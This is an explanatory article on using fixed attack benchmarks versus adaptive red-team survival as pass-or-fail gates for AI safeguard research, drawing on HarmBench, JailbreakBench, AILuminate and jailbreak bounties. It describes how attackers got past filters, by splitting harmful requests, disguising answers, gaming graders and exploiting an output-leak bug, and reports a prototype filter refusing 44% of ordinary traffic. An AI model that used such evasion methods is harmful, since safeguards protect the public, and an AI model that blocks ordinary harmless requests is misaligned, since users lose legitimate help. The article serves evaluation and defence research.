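# Fixed attack benchmarks and red-team survival as gates for robustness research

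## What a robustness gate is and what it has to decide

A robustness gate is a pass-or-fail test, with terms fixed in advance, of how well an AI system resists attack. Funding for a research project, the start of the project's next phase, or the public release of a model depends on the result. Most of the argument about such gates concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers rely on safeguards to keep these models from helping with serious crimes, and people keep finding ways around the safeguards.

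Suppose a team has built a filter that sits around a chatbot and blocks help with chemical weapons. The filter checks what the user types and what the model writes back, and stops the exchange if either looks dangerous. A funder has paid for one year of this work and must decide whether to pay for another. It could write the gate in any of these ways:

- Of 400 stored attacks, fewer than 1% get through (three successes pass, four fail).
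- Experts attack the filter for 500 hours and find no universal jailbreak.
- Finding a universal jailbreak costs at least $10,000.

These measure different things, and the same filter could easily pass one and fail another, even though each could be mistaken for a plain statement that the filter works.

### Attacks and attackers

A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, though each test sets its own threshold for "most". In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study that attacked twelve published defences, likewise treats jailbreaks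 as attacks against the intent of the model's designer and prompt injections as attacks against the intent of its user, who may lose private data or files.

Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, defines it by its mechanism, which is joining untrusted text to a prompt written by a more trusted party. Under that definition, a user can also carry out a prompt injection. The narrower sense, which excludes attacks by the user, is more useful for writing gates because the two kinds of attacker have different goals and attack from different positions. The invented filter has to withstand jailbreaks, but a gate for an assistant that reads its owner's email would need to include prompt injections as well.

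The 400 stored attacks are a fixed attack suite, which is chosen before the test and does not change in response to the defence. The experts with 500 hours are adaptive attackers, who study the defence and change their attacks based on what fails. A survival gate is one that a defence passes when independent adaptive attackers, with stated access and effort, produce no qualifying break. The 500 hours are the attacker budget, the limit on effort, which a tester can also state in queries, computation or money. The $10,000 gate treats effort as the result instead of a limit. It measures the cost to break, which is how much the attackers had to spend before they succeeded.

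In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences that drew mostly on image classifiers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that running the best known attacks is not enough. Researchers tuned those attacks against older defences, so the attacks may fail on a new one for reasons that have little to do with its strength. Carlini and colleagues call testing without adapting the attacks to the defence "of very limited utility". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same rule to systems that learn to predict their surroundings: a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can keep trying.

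### Threat models and access

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, because without one nobody can say what result would refute the defender's claim. The threat model also limits what counts as a break. If a defence is claimed to resist one kind of change to an image, fooling it with another kind is useful research but does not count as a break. An insider who switches off the invented filter has probably not broken it, unless the threat model covers insiders. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, adds that success rates measured under different threat models cannot be compared directly.

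Access comes in levels. Nasr and colleagues use three:

- **Full access to the model's internals** ("white-box"). The attacker has the architecture and all the parameters, can watch internal states, and can compute how a small change in the input would shift the output.
- **Output scores.** The attacker can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities the model gives to possible next pieces of text.
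- **Text only.** The attacker sees the finished answer and nothing else.

Vassilev and colleagues place "grey-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists the most limited case, a "no-box" attacker who cannot query the system at all.

A gate should state whether attackers know how the defence works, as well as whether they have the model's parameters. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, guards against prompt injection by running the model a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's and checking whether the same actions recur. The researchers' automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without details of this design and in 95% with them. Security engineers usually assume the better-informed attacker.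 Under Kerckhoffs's principle (1883), a defender may keep a replaceable secret such as a key, but should expect the enemy to learn the design. A gate that specifies only "500 expert hours" is therefore incomplete, because 500 hours from people who have never heard of the filter is a much weaker test than 500 hours from people who have read its documentation.

### What an attack success rate counts

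The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates often count goals rather than attempts, so a harmful request counts as a success if any of many attempts at it worked. If a single attempt works with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392.

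The 392 comes from a published comparison in which one jailbreak method got 392 sampled answers per request and scored 89%, while the other got a single final answer per request and scored 31%. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, each harmful request 50 times with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers turned up. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though under a different judge.

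The invented gate has the same problem. Suppose each stored attack has a one in a thousand chance of getting through on each try. A tester who runs each attack once should expect no successes, or perhaps one, and the filter passes. With 50 tries per attack, the tester should expect about 20 of the 400 to get through at least once, and the same filter fails badly. The "under 1%" threshold is incomplete unless the gate also specifies the number of tries per attack.

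### What turns a test into a gate

A test that attacks an AI system becomes a gate when it has a threshold set beforehand, a judge (a person or program that rules whether an output counts as a success), and a consequence for failing. Without the threshold, almost any result can look encouraging afterwards. A test with no consequence for failing is a measurement, which may be useful, but no decision depends on it.

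Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a real filter much like the invented one. First, 183 independent attackers tested a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and could earn up to $15,000. None of them found one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then ran 10,000 machine-written attacks against an updated version. The attacks worked 86% of the time on the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the filter on. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The filter held for five days, after which four participants got through all eight questions.

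Under the invented thresholds, a score of 4.4% fails the stored-attack gate. The prototype passes the 500-hour gate several times over, and the system in the demonstration very probably does too, given how long it lasted. With a budget of 3,700 hours, the demonstration system would have narrowly failed, because Anthropic ruled that one of the four winners had a universal jailbreak, another was borderline, and the other two fell short. In such a case a single ruling decides the result, so what the judge counts as a universal jailbreak matters a good deal.

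A filter that blocks every message would pass all three invented gates, because none of them accounts for harmless users. A gate therefore also needs a limit on over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests by a safeguard. Anthropic's prototype refused too many innocent questions and used a lot of computation. For the updated version, Anthropic measured 23.7% more computation and a 0.38% rise in refusals, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

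### Why robustness is hard to examine

Research funders have asked for similar tests for decades. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, left eight questions for any proposed project, and the agency still uses them. The last, as given in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, is: "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" Heilmeier's early work helped lay the foundation for liquid crystal displays, and an engineer can answer the question fairly directly for a display by measuring its brightness.

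Robustness concerns the worst case over attacks that nobody has tried yet. A few hundred random samples give a decent estimate of an average, but they do not find a maximum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure, so the system will almost certainly look flawless. An attacker searches for a failing input instead of sampling at random, and may need only one.

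Missing an attack can therefore only make a defence look more robust than it is. An untried attack may do more damage than any the testers tried, or break the defence with fewer resources, and 500 hours of red-teaming without a break don't rule out one in the 501st. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A robustness test can still be worth running, but passing it is weaker evidence than passing most engineering tests.

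### Research gates and release gates

A research gate is for deciding whether to fund the next phase of a project, whereas a release gate is for deciding whether to ship a particular model with particular safeguards. Most of the recent evidence comes from release testing, so anyone designing a research gate has to apply it with some care.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has examples of both parts of a robustness gate on research, a decision on whether a project continues and a test of resistance to attack, but they are separate. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for one of the agency's calls on AI safety, describes projects that run for 27 or 30 months with a "go/no-go" decision point after the first 12. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme funds teams to build security-critical software in eight-week sprints, and a central red team tries to break each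 verified system. Innovate UK Business Connect put the 2026 awards at £2.5m to £3.5m for each team of builders and £2m to £3m for the red team. But ARIA's programme page attaches no funding consequence to the red team's findings. A funder that based the 12-month decision on such findings would have a robustness gate on research.

Anthropic's tests concern release, or at least preparation for it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy as it then stood, the company could deploy more dangerous models only if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it hoped the filter would help to meet that condition. Its prototype shows that a decision about release can differ from a decision about funding further research. The prototype was a poor candidate for release because it was slow to run and refused too readily, but it had just survived 3,000 hours of attack, which was an excellent reason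 to fund the next phase of research.

The test conditions also differ. During the public demonstration, Anthropic left the filter unchanged and gave attackers an automatic grader that showed when an answer was good enough. Anthropic notes that real criminals wouldn't have one, and that in real use its staff could watch for suspicious accounts and patch holes. Those are fair points for a release gate, because the filter is released together with the people watching it. There is more reason to leave them out of a research gate, which tests the filter as an idea.

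### False passes and false fails

A gate gives a false pass when it passes a defence that lacks the resistance the gate is meant to establish, and a false fail when it fails a defence that has it. The obvious source of false passes is attacks missing from the test. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, a published defence against prompt injection, and found that it let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of attacks from their adaptive search.

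A judge's errors can raise or lower the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score equals the true success rate times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the scores are 60% and 46% because the judge makes the two kinds of mistake in different proportions on each system.

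Near a strict threshold, small errors by the judge can change whether a filter passes. If the invented filter truly lets through 0.5% of the stored attacks, and the judge mistakes 1% of harmless outputs for harmful ones, the expected score is about 1.5% and a good filter fails. If the judge instead misses half the real successes, a filter that truly lets through 1.5% has an expected score of 0.75% and passes. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand every output that the judge counted as a success, which removes the false alarms but doesn't find the successes the judge missed.

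Which of the two errors is worse also depends on where the gate is used. If a release gate wrongly passes a filter meant to block help with chemical weapons, the public bears the risk, which seems much worse than a needless delay. Early in a research programme, the balance is less clear. A weak idea that is funded for another year will probably face a harder test later, but a good idea that loses its funding may never be tested again, in which case nobody finds out that the gate was wrong.

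## The case for scores on a fixed attack suite

A team that loses its funding at a gate will want to know whether it faced the same test as every other team. With a fixed attack suite, the funder can prove that it did by running the same attacks on every team's filter. Panels of human attackers can't provide the same consistency, because one panel may be more skilled or productive than another, and people who have attacked one filter will know more when they attack the next.

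Anyone with the files can also repeat the test and check the result. Once somebody has collected the attacks, another run takes little effort, so a team can test every new version of its filter instead of waiting a year for a result. Frequent runs make small gains visible. If a change cuts the successful attacks from 12 in 400 to 3, the team can look up which ones it stopped, whereas hearing that experts failed to break in again gives it very little information. Human testing is also hard to scale, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HarmBench* that it cannot explore the full range of situations a language model might meet.

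Finally, the target does not change after both sides sign the contract. A team that agreed to resist 400 particular attacks cannot fail because somebody invented a new one in month eleven. Perhaps a team that cannot resist the new attack deserves to fail, but a funder that wanted protection against unknown attacks should have asked for it at the start.

### HarmBench

By early 2024 researchers had published many automated attacks on language models, but most papers used their own test. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. They built HarmBench as a common test, designed to be broad, give comparable results and use metrics that are hard to game. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a remedy for fragmented testing.

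For breadth, HarmBench has 510 "behaviours", each a harmful thing that a public chatbot shouldn't do. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. The researchers wrote them by hand, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. A test then runs as follows:

1. An attack method takes a behaviour and produces test cases, which are prompts meant to elicit it.
2. The target model answers each prompt, always choosing the likeliest next word or word fragment.
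3. An automatic judge rules on each answer. For most behaviours the judge is a language model that the researchers trained for the job. For copyright, a program checks whether the answer contains the protected text.
4. The judge's rulings across all the test cases give the attack success rate.

Outside the copyright cases, a clear attempt at the harmful task counts as a failure even if the answer is wrong. For example, a model still fails the test if the malicious code it writes doesn't run. Scoring compliance separately from competence keeps a weak model from looking safe just because it can't do the task.

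Whether scores are comparable depends on details that earlier papers had ignored. Under one older judging method, the answer length that testers allowed could change the success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that models produce). To make the scores harder to game, Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on awkward cases, such as answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, and found that many commonly used judges did badly. They also set aside 100 behaviours for development and banned tuning attacks or defences on the other 410.

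HarmBench fixes its attack methods more than its prompts. Several of the attacks search for new wording against each model, which makes them harder to resist than a stored list of prompts, but nobody redesigns a method when it fails.

The first comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. Every attack did poorly against at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, contrary to earlier findings. The researchers also trained their own defence against GCG, a strong automated attack. GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most robust model, but the defence helped less against attacks that didn't resemble GCG. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show what researchers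 can learn from a common test, including early evidence of weaknesses in their own defence.

### JailbreakBench

HarmBench took a fair amount of compute to run. GCG needed about 20 minutes on a high-end chip to produce one test case against a small model, so 400 cases would take more than five days. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) avoids repeating this work by archiving the attack prompts, along with the models' answers and the settings. Anyone testing a new defence can replay the prompts and only has to generate one answer to each.

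The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless half checks for over-refusal. Llama 2 looked very strong against most of the stored attacks, but it refused more than 60% of the harmless requests even with no added defence.

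To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority view of three human experts on 300 answers. Agreement ranged from 56% for a judge that looks for set phrases to 90.7% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. HarmBench's judge agreed 78.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless answers. GPT-4 did about as well as Llama 3, but its owner can change it at any time, so the researchers chose Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download and keep. A funder that sets a gate today for a decision in a year needs a judge that will still be available and unchanged then.

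Chao and colleagues call the success rate from replaying stored prompts a lower bound on the worst-case rate, because the attackers found those prompts on models without the defence. They therefore leave the attack methods open in their pipeline and expect researchers to adapt attacks to each new defence.

### AILuminate and the Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics, runs a set of safety tests called AILuminate. In October 2025 it added a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and makes a commercial argument for common tests. Without independent measurement, it argues, a company with unusually secure models has no way to show that they are secure, and so has little reason to keep improving them.

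The benchmark's main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack

Testers first give the model 1,200 plain prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. They then apply every attack tactic to every prompt and use the same judge for both rounds. Across 39 text models, the share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, and 35 of the 39 dropped by at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

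Goel and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before a release. A gate would also need a minimum score under attack, because a model that is already unsafe before the attack has less room to get worse. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards, at 6.41 points, but also the lowest share of safe answers under attack, at 52.87%.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The text test covers only single exchanges in English and two families of attack, and it leaves out attacks like GCG that use computation to search for effective wording. They tested only models with downloadable weights and did not name them. The score depends heavily on the choice of tactics, because each counts equally and weak ones dilute strong ones. They also say that the grades do not measure risk, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

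The judge's errors are a bigger problem. In a check against labelled examples, it passed 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe ones as unsafe. At that rate, a perfectly safe model would appear unsafe about 30% of the time, yet the 39 models averaged only 20% before the attacks. So the judge must have raised fewer false alarms on the plain prompts than on the labelled examples, which the researchers had altered with the attack techniques. If the attacks cause false alarms, part of the gap between the scores before and after attack comes from the judge, and subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove it. Taken at face value, the same error rates imply that about 19% of answers under attack were really unsafe, rather than the reported 40%. MLCommons says the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, which seems to rule out using version 0.5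 as a gate.

Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, with hidden prompts, for the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed the benchmark as a version 0.5 draft.

### What three successes in 400 can establish

Suppose the invented chemical-weapons filter lets through three of its 400 stored attacks, and the judge makes no mistakes. The score is 0.75%, which passes a gate set at "under 1%". If the 400 are a random sample from a larger pool of similar attacks, the success rate across the whole pool could still be rather different. The Wilson interval gives a range for it:

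(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.0075), n is the number of cases (400), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 0.3% to 2.2%. (The simpler textbook formula gives a lower limit below zero, which is why statisticians prefer Wilson's for rare events.)

The 1% threshold is well inside that range, so whether a filter passes depends heavily on luck. A filter with a true rate of 1.5% would allow three or fewer successful attacks, and therefore pass, about 15% of the time. One with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about 14% of the time. Even ten times as many cases might not settle the result, since 30 successful attacks in 4,000 gives an interval of about 0.5% to 1.1%, which still includes the threshold.

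Fixed suites are better at comparing two versions of a filter, because both versions face the same attacks. If the old version let through 12 of the 400 and the new one lets through three, their separate intervals overlap (the old version's is 1.7% to 5.2%). But if those three are all among the original 12, nine cases improved and none got worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all nine would go in the same direction only about 0.4% of the time. A funder could sensibly base a gate on this kind of comparison. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, suggests that companies do something similar by blocking deployment when success rates worsen for the leading attack procedures and types of content.

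These calculations apply only to other cases drawn in the same way. Even for those, they overstate the precision, because people choose the attacks in real suites by hand, and 400 cases made from 20 techniques carry less information than 400 unrelated ones. The interval doesn't cover other kinds of attack. In the JailbreakBench results, three of the four stored attacks succeeded against Llama 2 on 0%, 3% and 0% of behaviours, and the fourth succeeded on 90%. An interval calculated from the first three would not have predicted the fourth result. Other kinds of attack have similarly broken several published defences that had low scores on fixed suites.

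### Noise in the comparisons

Even the claim that everyone faces the same test is doubtful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that noise in current tests can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. The usual datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some researchers use as few as 40, often without explaining how they chose them.

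Small differences in set-up can also change the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in six ways that a careful researcher might have picked, varying details including the model's numerical precision and input format. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with the developer's standing instructions in place, and fell to 47% without them. A team could therefore report a 14-point improvement, even by accident, without changing its defence.

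Judges also disagree with each other. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that they differed by up to 25% on particular attacks and up to 24% on particular models. A new defence can make this worse by changing the style of a model's answers so that a judge trained on older answers misclassifies them.

Sometimes the prompts themselves are flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it helpfully counts as broken. They judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy for only one of the ten prompts on political activities. In their view, success rates support a comparison of safety if the underlying quantities are comparable (based on the same number of tries, for instance) and each score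 is a valid measure of its quantity.

### How far standardisation can repair them

Defenders of fixed suites can accept nearly all of this and reply that it is an argument for better suites. Most of the remedies are routine and available. Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, published set-ups, equal attack budgets, several judges, and human checks. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, also calls for standard procedures and unified metrics, though it admits that a universal system may seem an unlikely goal.

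The reply is stronger for a gate than for the research literature. Much of the noise that Beyer and colleagues describe comes from separate groups making separate choices, and a funder can write a single set of choices into the contract. This should largely meet the first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions. Shared toolkits already exist, but Beyer and colleagues say that researchers often avoid them as inflexible and unreliable, and that academics get little credit for maintaining them. A funder can pay for the maintenance and require grantees to use the toolkit.

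Larger datasets are harder to justify because they raise the cost of a run. Beyer and colleagues concede that a small set can detect a large effect, and cite work in which 50 prompts were plenty to show that adapted attacks succeed very often. That doesn't help much with a threshold of 1%, where a single case in 400 separates a pass from a fail.

Judges are also hard to fix, because if everyone uses the same judge, they all share its mistakes. Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 examples for each new attack or defence. This would catch a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time. But if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a check of 100 harmless answers has about a 37% chance of finding no errors, and a 1% error rate can be enough to fail a good filter. A strict gate therefore needs much more human checking than a typical paper does.

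Finally, a fixed suite is easy to train for. Beyer and colleagues show that a model looks more robust when its training data resembles the test, and a team whose funding depends on 400 public attacks has a strong incentive to train on them. Beyer and colleagues propose separate training and test sets, with new hidden cases at regular intervals. But outsiders can't repeat hidden tests, so the suite would lose some of the openness that made it attractive. As a compromise, a third party could withhold half of the attacks until the funding decision and then publish them.

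## The case for surviving adaptive, independent attackers

Withholding some of the attacks keeps a team from training on them, but those attacks still aren't adapted to the team's filter, because someone chose them beforehand, perhaps before the filter existed. A real attacker would look at the filter first, try something, and use the result to decide what to try next.

Adapting to a filter's reactions can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose an attack on the invented chemical-weapons filter has five features with ten possible settings each, and only one of the 100,000 combinations works. A suite of 400 random combinations has a 0.4% chance of including it. But if the filter's reactions show when any single setting is right, an attacker can work through the features one at a time and needs at most 50 tries. Real filters don't provide such clear feedback, but an attacker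 can learn from anything that separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

Security engineers therefore judge a defence by how it does against the best attacker it is likely to face. If the filter stops 399 of the 400 stored attacks, the attack success rate is 0.25% and the filter passes the "under 1%" gate. But it gives very little protection against someone who knows the remaining attack and can use it on any question.

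### Kerckhoffs's principle

The principle that a defender should expect the enemy to learn the design comes from military ciphers. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist, reasoned that many people have to know how a system works, and some of them will talk or lose their equipment. An army can change a key overnight, but it can't replace the whole system every time somebody is careless. A fair test therefore gives the attacker everything except the key.

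A chatbot filter has nothing quite like a cipher's key. Its owner can keep the parameters secret, but attackers learn a little about them from every message the filter blocks or lets through, and changing them means retraining and retesting the filter. If anything, this is a reason to apply the principle more strictly to filters than to ciphers. Anthropic followed the principle at least partly in the first test of its filter by describing the system's architecture to the attackers.

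Some testers get much more than the design. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), outside testers of that model's safeguards could read the monitoring model's reasoning and see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each message. Real attackers can't see this, and Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require assuming they can, because it concerns knowledge of how a system works rather than live access to its monitoring. A break found with this much access is very useful for repairs, but it is a weaker reason to block a release than a break found without it. Surviving such a test would be stronger evidence of robustness.

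### Why the attackers should be outsiders

People who build a defence test it against the attacks they have thought of, which they have usually already designed it to stop. If they overlook an attack, they neither design the defence to stop it nor test whether it does.

When Anthropic ran its machine-written attacks against the updated filter, no single technique got answers to all ten target questions, and the company took this as a sign that the filter would resist universal jailbreaks. Outsiders found a universal jailbreak within a week of the public demonstration opening. The demonstration used its own set of eight questions, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but the company's own attacks had clearly not covered what determined outsiders would try.

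When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, it used over 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also attacked the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

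AISI had the privileged view described above, so an ordinary attacker would presumably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported and released the model, although AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI was using the attackers to find flaws to repair, and the model would have failed the gate if its release had depended on surviving them.

An attacker's independence depends partly on how they are paid. A prize hunter earns money only by breaking the defence, whereas a contractor gets paid either way and probably hopes for another contract. But contractors can build up knowledge that new attackers lack. OpenAI says its private testing organisations have worked with it over many launches and so don't start from scratch with each model. A funder may reasonably want both kinds of attacker, and should at least make sure the team under test doesn't choose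 or pay them.

### How a bounty runs

A bounty pays outsiders for breaks that they report. A time-boxed challenge closes on a fixed date, and may or may not offer a prize. Anthropic ran its first test as a bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, and published an unusual amount of detail. Anthropic went through these steps:

1. It wrote a task list of ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models without safeguards answered the questions, and their answers supplied a marking scheme for each one.
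2. It gave attackers access to the guarded model and explained how the system worked.
3. It recruited attackers through a public call, which drew 800 applications. A Claude model scored applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, from professors and professional testers to newcomers. By its estimate 183 became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the filter at least three times.
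4. It set a reward of up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak answered.
5. It judged the reports. An answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of a typical unguarded answer. For most of the programme, attackers could find out which of their answers had passed and resubmit once.

More than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four got one to the hardest. A gate with ten questions as hard as that one would be far easier for a defence to pass. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

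Anthropic had no direct record of the hours participants worked, so it estimated them from usage logs, calibrated against reports from 69 participants, who may have exaggerated their time. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The company's headline figure of "over 3,000" reflects the cautious, lower end of that range. A funder whose gate required 5,000 hours could not have determined from this estimate whether the requirement had been met.

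### What the attackers found at Anthropic

The 183 attackers filed 113 reports, and Anthropic set aside 28 as inapplicable or superseded. Nine of the rest contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none contained passing answers to all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report had more than five passing answers. Even the most successful attacker's combined reports had passing answers to only six questions.

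One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to involve a bug that let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer. Anthropic blamed the installation rather than the filter, which is fair to the filter, but an attacker would have gotten the extra text either way. Replaying stored attacks on the filter alone would never have found the bug.

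Many attackers also exploited the grading by asking harmless-sounding versions of the questions, or by getting very long answers that happened to include enough of the right keywords. Anthropic read such answers and judged many of them much less useful to a criminal than their scores suggested, so the scores probably overstate what the attackers achieved.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. This is a major limitation, because blocking dangerous answers is easier when a system refuses nearly half of all requests.

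The public demonstration, from 3 to 10 February 2025, tested a version of the filter that was meant to be usable. The 339 attackers in the headline result, who held over 300,000 chats, include only people who passed at least one of the eight levels. Across all participants, Anthropic recorded 13,960 users, more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. On the third day, the company announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. A team of two won the larger prize. Anthropic paid the four successful entrants $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for the two who had missed the original ones.

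Attackers found no universal jailbreak in two months, but they found one in a week of the later demonstration, after Anthropic had cut refusals. Cutting refusals may have made the system less robust, but the demonstration was also open to anyone, used different questions, and graded answers automatically as people went along. We can't tell from these results how much each change contributed.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported bounties on four designs, including a new implementation of the older one. Attackers had got past the older design by breaking up harmful requests or disguising the answers, so the newer designs evaluate each answer together with the question that prompted it. Anthropic counted a break as "high-risk" if it got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. This section calls a break universal only if it got all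 eight answered.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate filters for question and answer) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

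Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and made one high-risk break, which took them 30 hours to find. The filter refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added less than a twentieth as much computation as the older design did. This largely answers the complaint about the prototype, because the filter survived a long attack without turning away many harmless users.

No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, so it would have passed a survival gate based on the bounty. Expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, although Anthropic says they needed substantial effort and automated tools. How much an unclaimed prize proves therefore depends heavily on whether attackers like these tried to win it.

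### Prize rules and secrecy

OpenAI's bounties show that the rules of a contest can greatly change which attacks a surviving system has withstood. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get all five of its biological safety questions answered, from a fresh chat and without setting off moderation. The bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI vetted the entrants, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all findings.

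The GPT-5.5 bounty has five questions, compared with ten in OpenAI's 2025 bounties, which should make the main prize easier to win. But the 2025 bounties also had a set prize for attacks that used several prompts. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered that way, and the GPT-5 bounty had much the same terms. Under the GPT-5.5 rules, an attacker who needed a different prompt for each question could get only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. A criminal could use those same prompts to get all five answers, so the main prize could go unclaimed even if the model is unsafe in practice.

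Paying only the first winner also weakens the incentive, because entrants who suspect someone else has already won have less reason to continue. Anthropic's first bounty paid per report and by the number of questions answered, which gave people a reason to submit partial successes. Those partial successes are useful for a research gate even when the defence passes.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The company did not say in that announcement whether anyone had won, and testing of GPT-5.5 still had more than two weeks to run. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone had won, since a company might raise a prize because nobody has won it or because it wants better attackers.

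There are good reasons to keep prompts secret if they extract help with biological weapons. The number of entrants, the hours they spent and the number of breaks are much less sensitive, and Anthropic published all three for its first test. A funder that uses a private bounty as a gate should make access to the full results part of the agreement. Otherwise it will have to take the developer's word for them.

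### The cost of human attackers

Bounties cost little per hour of attack, because most attackers win nothing. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first test, or about $20 per estimated hour of attack. The demonstration cost $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 an hour for the 339 attackers in the headline result. These figures exclude computing and the staff time spent running the programme and checking reports. A retained team costs far more. ARIA set aside £2m to £3m for the red team in its Safeguarded AI programme.

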